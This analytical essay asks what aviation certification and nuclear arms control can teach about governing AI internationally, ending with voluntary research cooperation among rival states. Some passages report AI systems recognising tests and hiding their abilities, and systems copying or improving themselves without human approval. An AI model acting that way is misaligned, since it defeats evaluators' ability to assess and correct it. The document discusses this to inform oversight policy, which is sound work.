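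Russell illustrated the present situation with an invented history of flight. After the Wright brothers, the industry gives up on engines and breeds larger and larger birds, until some have wingspans of 150 to 200 feet and can carry passengers. The breeders ask the FAA to certify them. The FAA refuses until the breeders have proof of safety, because in every test the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress and get rid of the rules. Russell told the story again in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). This time the breeders said they could give no guarantees because they didn't know how the birds worked.

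The comparison with biology has some basis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier *International AI Safety Report*, which compared our understanding of general-purpose models to our understanding of "growing brains or biological cells" rather than of aeroplanes. Developers set up a training process and then study what comes out, which is why Russell sees the missing guarantees as the companies' own problem.

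But in Russell's story a working aeroplane is already available, and AI has no equivalent yet. His own alternatives are still research projects, so a strict rule would delay the use of AI for some time. Aviation didn't begin with proof of safety. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the US government began to certify aircraft only after a law of 1926, when engineers had already learned from more than two decades of crashes. Russell is asking AI developers for proof before they have had comparable experience. He can reply that some AI failures would kill everyone, which is a good argument about loss of control but a much weaker one about ordinary faults.

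If the summary is accurate, he also overstates what certifiers demand. According to the summary, he said an aircraft engine must run continuously for 80,000 hours without failure. That would take more than nine years, whereas the standard American endurance test takes 150 hours. A short test is enough because engineers know how metal wears and can calculate how the engine will hold up over longer use, which they can't yet do for AI models.

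### The Boeing 737 MAX

Russell's example of certification going wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. According to Stellar Moments, Boeing bypassed certification to rush the aircraft to market, and the crashes cost about $80 billion. Russell concluded that "the United States lost its leadership in commercial aviation because of deregulation".

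The official findings support much of this, but the FAA did certify the aircraft in 2017, so Boeing did not bypass certification. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. New software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten and called the result catastrophic.

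The committee stressed that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. The process failed because the regulator relied on Boeing for its knowledge. This account is more troubling for licensing than Russell's, because enforcing the process would not have fixed the problem. An AI regulator would probably rely on companies even more.

The case also shows that a mature system can be slow to apply the lessons of a crash. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU a day later, and the United States on 13 March. Foreign governments could act before the FAA, the world's most influential aviation regulator,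 because they controlled their own airspace.

Russell also draws the lesson that liability is a strong incentive for safety, because companies that must pay for harm need insurance, and insurers demand safety. But Boeing was already liable when it designed the 737 MAX, and that didn't prevent the crashes. Liability also can't deter anyone from causing a catastrophe so severe that no courts survive to hear a lawsuit.

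### One in a billion

Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Aviation regulators already do this for failures of an aircraft's systems, and Russell has suggested figures for acceptable risk from AI.

| Event | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| Major aircraft failure, such as one that greatly adds to the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
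| Hazardous aircraft failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, which could destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear meltdown (Russell's premise) | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Human extinction (Russell's suggestion) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year |

European certification guidance explains where the aviation target comes from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave a target of one serious accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

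Engineers calculate the figure because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to confirm it by flying. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The method works only if engineers know the failure rates and the systems are independent. Regulators also set some requirements that apply however unlikely a failure is. Touzet and colleagues note that an airliner must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

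In an interview reproduced in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell derived his own figure more simply. He took the acceptable chance of a meltdown and made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". His limit is, if anything, lenient, because most people would consider extinction far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown.

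In January 2026 Russell compared a 20% chance of extinction from AI with a limit of one in 100 million a year. How far AI exceeds that limit depends on the period over which the 20% is spread. Over a century, it works out at about 0.22% a year, or roughly 220,000 times the limit. Over a decade, it is 2.2% a year, or 2.2 million times the limit. Even if the 20% were a thousand times too high, AI would still exceed the limit over either period.

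That makes the comparison robust, but it still compares a calculated limit with an opinion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) has a version in which Boeing's head of safety warns passengers before take-off of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Boeing's engineers could support such a number with failure rates, which AI developers don't have.

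Touzet and colleagues give several reasons for this. AI has little accident history. Developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic, and its behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to other settings. Capability tests show what a model could do, which is only one factor in how likely it is to cause harm.

Two other problems would make the engineers' multiplication invalid. As Russell pointed out, attackers search for whatever weakness exists, whereas metal fatigue is not deliberate. And if one copy of a model checks another, both may have the same flaw, so their failures are not independent.

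Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers map how harm could occur and have experts estimate the likelihood of each step. Regulators could then compare the results with limits set in advance. This would open the guesswork to scrutiny, though the estimates would still be far less certain than those for an aircraft. They also want firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, which they think will require AI that people can verify. Borrowing more of aviation's paperwork would help only a little. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's demands for complete, structured documents could apply to the written rules for an AI system's behaviour, but not to the system itself. Complete rules would help an auditor, but they can't guarantee that the model will follow them.

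### A body to certify regulators

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed adapting ICAO's system of oversight to civilian AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states rather than companies. A certified state would license large training projects, the companies that run them and big data centres. Other members would refuse goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to sell that state advanced chips.

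Two features improve on the aviation system. A state might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified, so penalties would apply automatically unless a government acted to stop them. And a state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Countries with leading laboratories would do their own inspections, which would keep foreign officials away from trade secrets.

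That last feature is also the weak point, because the United States and China would each have to trust the other's regulator with the most sensitive checks. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests align on aviation but diverge on AI, and that software is harder to stop at a border than a physical product.

Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. The Bletchley summit that autumn produced a declaration instead, and by December 2026 no such organisation existed. Researchers have continued to develop the idea. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) took his models from nuclear energy and proposed that only states with certified regulation should be able to import advanced chips. He thought such institutions might take years or decades to build. The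 details of these proposals date quickly. Trager and colleagues had offered 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute as an example licensing threshold, and a year later Belfield described a figure 100 times higher as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

Later papers are more cautious about copying a single organisation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that combine functions from ICAO and several other organisations, and suggests a patchwork of overlapping institutions may emerge instead. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO's combination of common standards, investigations and audits, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing models.

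### How far the comparison holds

Air crashes happen often enough for investigators to learn from them, and each does limited harm. The deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and the industry survived to change its procedures. AI incidents such as fraud, break-ins and defaced websites are also frequent and limited in harm, so aviation's methods of reporting and inquiry suit them well. Those methods are of little use for an accident that leaves nobody able to apply the lessons.

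Airlines also want common rules, because an aircraft that can't land abroad earns nothing on international routes. AI companies would similarly benefit from one set of tests instead of dozens. But a laboratory can do its most dangerous work before it has anything to sell, when losing access to foreign markets is only a distant threat.

Shared aviation rules worked even without a superpower. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, 26 years after the organization's founding convention was signed. Its absence did little harm to other countries' passengers, because a badly maintained airliner endangers mainly the people on board and below. An AI agreement could not wait that long for the United States or China to join.

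AI also changes faster than aircraft do. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so its certificate remains informative for a long time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points out that rapid progress keeps changing what any audit before release has to assess, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness.

Finally, Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft. The negotiators could leave out the aircraft that rival governments cared about most, because airliners and bombers are separate machines under separate authorities. Military and civilian AI are harder to separate, because the same model that finds software flaws for a company's security team can find them for a military hacking unit. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar difficulty, because the technology that enriches uranium for power stations can also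 enrich it for bombs.

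## What does nuclear technology show about agreement between rivals?

Nuclear technology can be used for both power and weapons, and governments built a separate system to deal with the dangers of each. Comparisons with AI often confuse the two. In the system for preventing accidents at civil reactors, national regulators license and inspect the plants, and governments have to do little more than report to one another. In the system for controlling weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, sends inspectors into countries' plants to check that nobody is diverting material to make bombs. Russell means the safety system when he says AI should become more like nuclear power, while people who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want something closer to the inspections for weapons.

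### What Chernobyl changed

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident nearly three days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for two new agreements. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

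Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must tell its neighbours and the IAEA about a release "forthwith", but only if the contamination is likely to cross a border and matter for another country's safety. *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that Boris Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, explained the delay over Chernobyl by saying that officials had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. A government that made the same mistake under the convention would believe it had no duty to report. The Netherlands wanted states to report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant, a condition that is much easier to establish. The conference referred that proposal to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

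After twelve years, no state had formally invoked the notification convention, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1998). In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. French scientists estimated that the release was large enough to have required protective measures near its source, though it was harmless by the time it reached other countries, according to AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). European regulators traced it to between the Volga and the Urals. They asked Russia to allow on-site measurements but did not get permission, according to ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106*. Even if Russia was the source, it could argue that the convention did not require it to report the release, because the dose abroad was so small.

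The second agreement, on assistance, requires less of states and has been used more. Each state decides whether to help and on what terms. Brazil invoked it in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. The IAEA later coordinated help for El Salvador, Vietnam and others, whether or not they had signed. A government that asks for help has already decided to admit that something went wrong, so reluctance to disclose an accident doesn't weaken this agreement as it does the first.

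### Reactor safety by peer review

The end of communism in Eastern Europe drew attention to the region's ageing reactors, and work on a broader safety treaty began in 1991. Some governments hoped to give the IAEA power to inspect or close substandard plants. Negotiators removed every such provision before states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *24 Nations Endorse Diluted Nuclear Safety Pact* (1994). Bulgaria's six-reactor plant at Kozloduy shows why, since it supplied up to 40% of the country's electricity and employed 5,000 people in a ruined economy.

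Under the convention, each government writes a report on its own nuclear safety, and the others criticise it at a meeting every three years. The drafters left out detailed technical standards because they feared that a fixed text would stop safety from improving. This avoids the outdated rules that critics of an early AI treaty worry about, but it leaves little to enforce.

Japan told the other parties in 2010 that it had implemented the convention. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. Japan appears to have fallen short of its obligations on the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants, according to Hibbs (2015) in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, and nobody could compel it to do better.

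After the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making international reviews and safety standards compulsory. China, India and the United States refused because they saw this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Switzerland then proposed a narrower amendment with specific safety targets. Many parties could accept the targets for new reactors, but the United States and others with older plants objected that they would have to shut those plants down. Reactor manufacturers also lobbied their governments, worried that the wording might favour a competitor's design. In February 2015 the parties dropped the amendment and adopted a declaration instead.

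The dispute was mainly about existing plants. This supports Russell's view that regulation gets harder as investment grows, because a standard costs the owner much less if it is agreed before construction than after. But even after a visible disaster, and with a treaty already in force, the largest nuclear powers did not accept outside authority over their reactors.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was much more ambitious than anything that followed. In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. Acheson's advisers, led by David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the advisers explained in their report that an authority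 confined to enforcement would not know enough to recognise new threats, so it would need to do leading research of its own. They were trying to avoid the kind of dependence that the FAA has on Boeing's engineers.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch changed it to guarantee punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the UN Security Council. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Baruch presented this version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Soviet Union replied that states should destroy their bombs first and arrange the controls afterwards. The argument lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission responsible for the talks in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

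Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. In a later study, Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on Soviet suspicion that the plan would make America's lead permanent. Perhaps no terms would have worked, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

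Hiroshima had made the danger clear, but the United States and the Soviet Union still couldn't agree. An AI agreement that froze development while American companies were ahead would give China a reason for suspicion similar to the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the episode because it shows that a great power can seriously propose giving up a decisive technology, an idea that would have sounded naive in ordinary times.

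### A narrower bargain

The next attempts were less ambitious. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the IAEA was founded in 1957. Its founding statute requires it to promote the technology and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance is not used for military purposes. Belfield notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

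The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made safeguards a general obligation. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but any that joined had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they got the right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it.

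According to Boudreaux and colleagues, this cooperation became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping anyone else from getting the bomb. The rivals agreed most readily on restricting other countries, while their own arsenals continued to grow. The world total peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986. The two countries limited their missiles in 1972, but only after more than two decades of building weapons against each other.

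An AI agreement modeled on the treaty would leave the United States and China free to develop frontier AI while inspectors checked everyone else. That might reduce misuse by limiting who has dangerous systems, but it would do almost nothing about loss of control, because that is most likely to begin in the leading laboratories, which the agreement would exempt.

The NPT has done fairly well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. American security guarantees and pressure on allies also helped. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

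### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Safeguards work a little like a financial audit, with inspectors checking a state's accounts against what is actually in its plants. The state first declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. At a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, inspectors then calculate how much is missing from the books:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

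Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 300 kg left. If inspectors measure 296 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for.

The IAEA judges whether that matters by using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the IAEA's figure is higher to allow for losses during manufacture. The missing 4 kg is therefore half a significant quantity. A skilled designer could make a bomb with less than 8 kg, so the figure is a practical standard for planning inspections, and falling below it does not guarantee safety. Inspectors aim to detect within a month any diversion of plutonium that has already been separated from spent fuel.

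The accounts alone aren't always enough. If measurements at the plant in the example are accurate to 1% of what passes through it in a year, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

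For decades this system had a large gap, because inspectors concentrated on the material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

North Korea showed a different limit of inspections. By 1994 the IAEA suspected it of hiding plutonium, and the government had barred inspectors from two facilities. When the IAEA condemned North Korea, the country left the agency. It tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had warned of the problem 12 years earlier, but they have no police powers, and other governments failed to stop the programme.

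### Scientists who met before their governments agreed

In 1955, Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing several agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the NPT. The conferences received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels presents Stuart Russell's IDAIS meetings as a counterpart for AI.

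The test ban shows that such meetings can reduce a technical obstacle, but politicians must still decide how much intrusion to accept. Governments disagreed about how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, Soviet and American scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, an idea the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon raised with Kennedy. But the Americans still wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would accept only three, so the treaty did not cover underground tests.

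IDAIS has begun in a similar way. At its third meeting, in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists jointly called for independent research into ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety. Such research could make an agreement easier to reach, as the seismic stations might have done. Six years passed between the first Pugwash meeting and the test ban, so it is too soon to judge IDAIS by the lack of a treaty.

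### How long each agreement took

The agreements differ enormously in speed.

| Agreement | Starting point | Time until adoption or signature | Time until in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Failed | Never |
| IAEA statute | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 7 months |
| NPT | UN resolution calling for a treaty, December 1961 | 6 years 7 months | 8 years 3 months |
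| Notification convention | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | IAEA conference, September 1991 | 2 years 9 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Swiss safety amendment | Proposal of December 2013, after Fukushima | Failed | Never |

A crisis preceded the fastest case of agreement, but also both failures. No single disaster led to the IAEA. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave arms control some urgency, but the NPT came more than five years later.

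Two other things help to explain why governments moved so quickly after Chernobyl. The notification convention required them to give up very little, and they already had a text to work from. In the two years before the explosion, the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents, drafted with Soviet help. The accident led governments to turn those guidelines into an obligation. Asked what the new agreement would have changed, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

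Within months, Chernobyl led to a duty to report nuclear accidents, but no international authority ever gained the power to license reactors. The executive who told Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case may therefore be expecting too much of one. The guidelines that were ready before the accident give Russell a better argument for starting early. He also has reason to worry about timing, because an AI treaty that took as long as the NPT would come into force in early 2035.

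### How scholars use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The main finding is that scholars' arguments seldom require the two technologies to be alike. Some scholars borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they adapt nuclear deterrence into a theory in which the threat of sabotage discourages any state from racing to superintelligence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, or cite radical plans such as Baruch's to show that governments have considered bold ideas before.

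The philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that even with that level of security, a leading AI laboratory would lose its key ideas to rivals and have very little time left for safety work. Anyone who plans to get ahead and then make the technology safe would need a reason to expect better secrecy than the Manhattan Project had.

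The review covers only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so it doesn't show how many experts find the comparison unhelpful. Counting how often an analogy is used also doesn't test whether any of its lessons are right. The underlying difficulty, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, is that there is only one historical case of states trying to bring the atomic bomb under international control.

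### Three objections to an IAEA for AI

Politicians, academics and companies began calling for an IAEA for AI in 2023. Belfield groups the criticism that followed into three objections, and some of his replies are stronger than others.

Critics say first that the IAEA rested on an agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that no such agreement exists for AI. Belfield answers that the main governments already see frontier AI as a national security problem and that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. Both points have weakened since he wrote in September 2024. Four months later, President Trump revoked the order that required American developers to report their largest training runs, and the United Nations panel found that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests. Nuclear history supports a better reply, which is that rivals need overlapping interests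 more than they need the same view of the risk. Washington and Moscow agreed about the danger in 1946 but made no progress then. They made progress later because each wanted something the other could give.

The second objection is that inspectors can count plutonium but not software. Belfield accepts this for a finished model, but notes that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy. He estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could use five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. The AI industry's suppliers are also easier to watch than the nuclear industry's. The controlled nuclear goods he examined have between six and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

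This is his strongest reply, but it works only until training ends. The owner of 8 kg of plutonium notices when it is stolen, whereas someone can copy a trained model while the owner still has the original, and others can then copy it again. An agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore have to act before or during training.

Belfield says that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and at monitoring for violations, though some critics call it a failure. He notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. The record described above mostly supports him, though detecting violations has been easier than ending them. But in September 2026 the UN secretary-general warned that attacks on nuclear facilities were rising and that the guardrails against proliferation were falling, according to China Daily's *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing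 nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026).

A warning without enforcement would be less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons, because governments might have less time to act on it. They had 12 years to deal with North Korea between the confrontation of 1994 and its first nuclear test. Nobody knows whether they would have even a year between discovering a forbidden training run and losing control of the resulting AI.

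### Companies, profits and falling costs

Belfield may understate three other differences. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, so a government could make promises on behalf of the people who did the work. In the United States, private companies build frontier AI, so the US government would have to pass laws to carry out an agreement, over the objections of firms that know more about the technology than it does. The small number of firms helps, and Belfield expected that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of them.

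Money is a greater obstacle. Under the NPT a country could give up the bomb and still have nuclear electricity, because a power station is not a weapon. With frontier AI, the system that earns the profit may also be the one that escapes control, so governments have no equally simple exchange to offer. Nuclear electricity was valuable enough for governments to resist outside authority over reactors in 1994 and again in 2015, and AI's promoters expect AI to be worth more than nuclear electricity ever was.

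Costs also fall much faster in AI than in nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or by half about every three months. Enriching uranium has become cheaper too, and in the 1980s and 1990s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But that technology took decades to spread, and a bomb still needs kilograms of material that is hard to make.

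The 280-fold figure describes the cost of using an existing model, and training at the frontier remains expensive. Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. For now, then, these two governments could restrain most of the work at the frontier. But a capability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when it is no longer at the frontier, and many more countries and companies may be able to afford it by then. The IAEA has used 8 kg as its standard for half a century because the physics of a bomb does not change. Any equivalent figure for AI would have to fall as developers learned to achieve the same results with less computing power.

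## What safety work could states share without a treaty?

Keeping a danger threshold for AI up to date would require regular measurements that rival governments believe. Governments can produce these without a treaty. Scientists and officials from many countries already assess evidence together, agree on research priorities and test models, and they have begun to set up ways to warn one another when something goes wrong. Participation in all this work is voluntary, which is its weakness.

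### Agreeing on the facts

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 wanted a common account of what frontier AI can do and how it might cause harm. This led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which has had two full editions and some shorter updates. About 30 people write it, according to Bengio and colleagues. Companies, charities, outside specialists and experts nominated by governments comment on the drafts. The government nominees may give only technical feedback, and Bengio, as chair, makes the final decisions.

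In climate science, by contrast, governments review the main summary of each report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and all must accept it. This is slow, but it makes it awkward for a government to dispute the text later. Governments can ignore Bengio's report more easily because they never agreed to its text, but its writers can publish quickly without negotiating the wording.

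They also make no policy recommendations, leaving politicians to settle the evidence dilemma themselves. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues reports that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025 and that most such efforts are voluntary, but it gives no advice on whether to make them compulsory.

The UN's scientific panel works under a similar restriction. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and asked for a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals. No country may have more than two members, UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest.

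These rules don't settle whether the members are independent. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, so governments have a say in who judges the evidence. Some members also have ties to the industry, including Wang Jian, one of the two from China, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Excluding everyone with such experience would leave few people who know how companies build frontier models, so disclosure is probably the best available remedy.

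When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to two, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States had been among the 30 countries, including China, that backed the interim edition of Bengio's report in May 2024 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). It is missing from the countries named in the 2026 edition, so its government has less reason to feel bound by the findings. The report still benefits from American expertise, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts.

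Both bodies mainly summarise published research, a limitation that grows as the leading companies hold back their strongest models. In the autumn of 2026, a few companies and governments had the best evidence about what AI could do to the world's encryption and kept most of it secret.

### Agreeing on what to study

The scientists who meet through IDAIS do recommend policy. At their first meeting in 2023, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing the following March they proposed red lines, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The statement from Venice, in September 2024, went furthest in describing institutions. It had three parts:

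- **Emergency preparedness.** Each state would have an authority for AI safety, and an international body would bring these authorities together. States would adopt a minimum set of measures: registration of models, disclosure, and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance.
- **Safety assurance.** Developers would have to show their own government's authority that a model would not cross red lines. The more capable the model, the stronger the evidence they would need. Monitoring would continue after release.
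- **Independent research.** States, companies and philanthropists would pay into global funds for research on safety and verification. The funds would grow to a significant fraction of what the world spends on AI research and development.

Only the research funds could start without new laws. The nearest equivalent so far is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with its Canadian counterpart and several companies and charities. It began with £15 million. By comparison, 1% of the five big technology companies' capital spending in 2026 would be $7.7 billion, about 400 times as much.

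Russell has also called for a research institute of global scale. The usual model for such proposals is the physics laboratory CERN, and that same 1% would cover CERN's yearly budget several times over. A single institute could fund experiments on very large models that no university can afford. It would also have to decide which countries' researchers could use its computers, and for what.

Singapore has taken a more modest approach by asking scientists to agree on a list of problems. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a first conference in April 2025, sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. After a second conference in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents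 had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The new edition gives priority to three problems. The first is growing misuse, especially for cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which Casper and Mindermann estimate are three to 12 months behind the frontier. They call the safety of these models a shared international interest because the risk crosses borders irreversibly once a developer publishes the weights. The third is AI that resists oversight, for example by noticing a test and hiding what it can do. Developers now use AI to supervise other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand that supervision.

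The new edition also has a companion report that gives ten principles for managing AI agents. Some are familiar from computer security, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires. Others address loss of control more directly, such as making sure people can interrupt an agent while it is working. Techniques for managing single agents are more mature than those for managing groups.

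Contributors to this list include staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Officials from several governments also contributed, but none from the American government. All of them spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

The documents also share several contributors. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting, and all four sit on the Singapore steering committee. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other three are senior advisers to it. Agreement among these documents is therefore not separate confirmation, but it does show that influential Chinese and Western scientists can maintain a common position for years.

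Publishing a list of problems doesn't ensure that anyone will solve them. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On child safety, they consider the science comparatively mature and say the obstacle is getting companies to adopt it.

### What rivals can share without arming each other

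American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety. Whether governments should encourage this depends on what the researchers share. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers.

Safety research can make AI more capable for everyone. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to get higher ratings. This made models better behaved, but it also made them much more useful, which helped start the race that safety researchers now worry about.

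A joint project can also help one side catch up with the other, or reveal secrets unrelated to AI. For example, a study of how AI might attack a power grid has to describe the grid's defences. A dishonest partner might plant a backdoor in shared software or use shared computers for other purposes.

Bucknall and colleagues then judged how far each danger applies to four kinds of work.

| Area of work | Why rivals could share it | Main danger | Judgement |
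|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for verifying claims about AI | Both sides can limit the checks to facts they have agreed to disclose | Inspecting hardware could reveal its weaknesses, and a partner could plant a backdoor | Well suited |
| Protocols and good practice | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | States may push for standards that favour their own companies | Well suited |
| Shared software and computers | They make it easier to repeat and combine research | Researchers could use the same tools to build stronger systems | Harder |
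| Tests of models | Countries could build on one another's results | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability can also improve the model | Harder |

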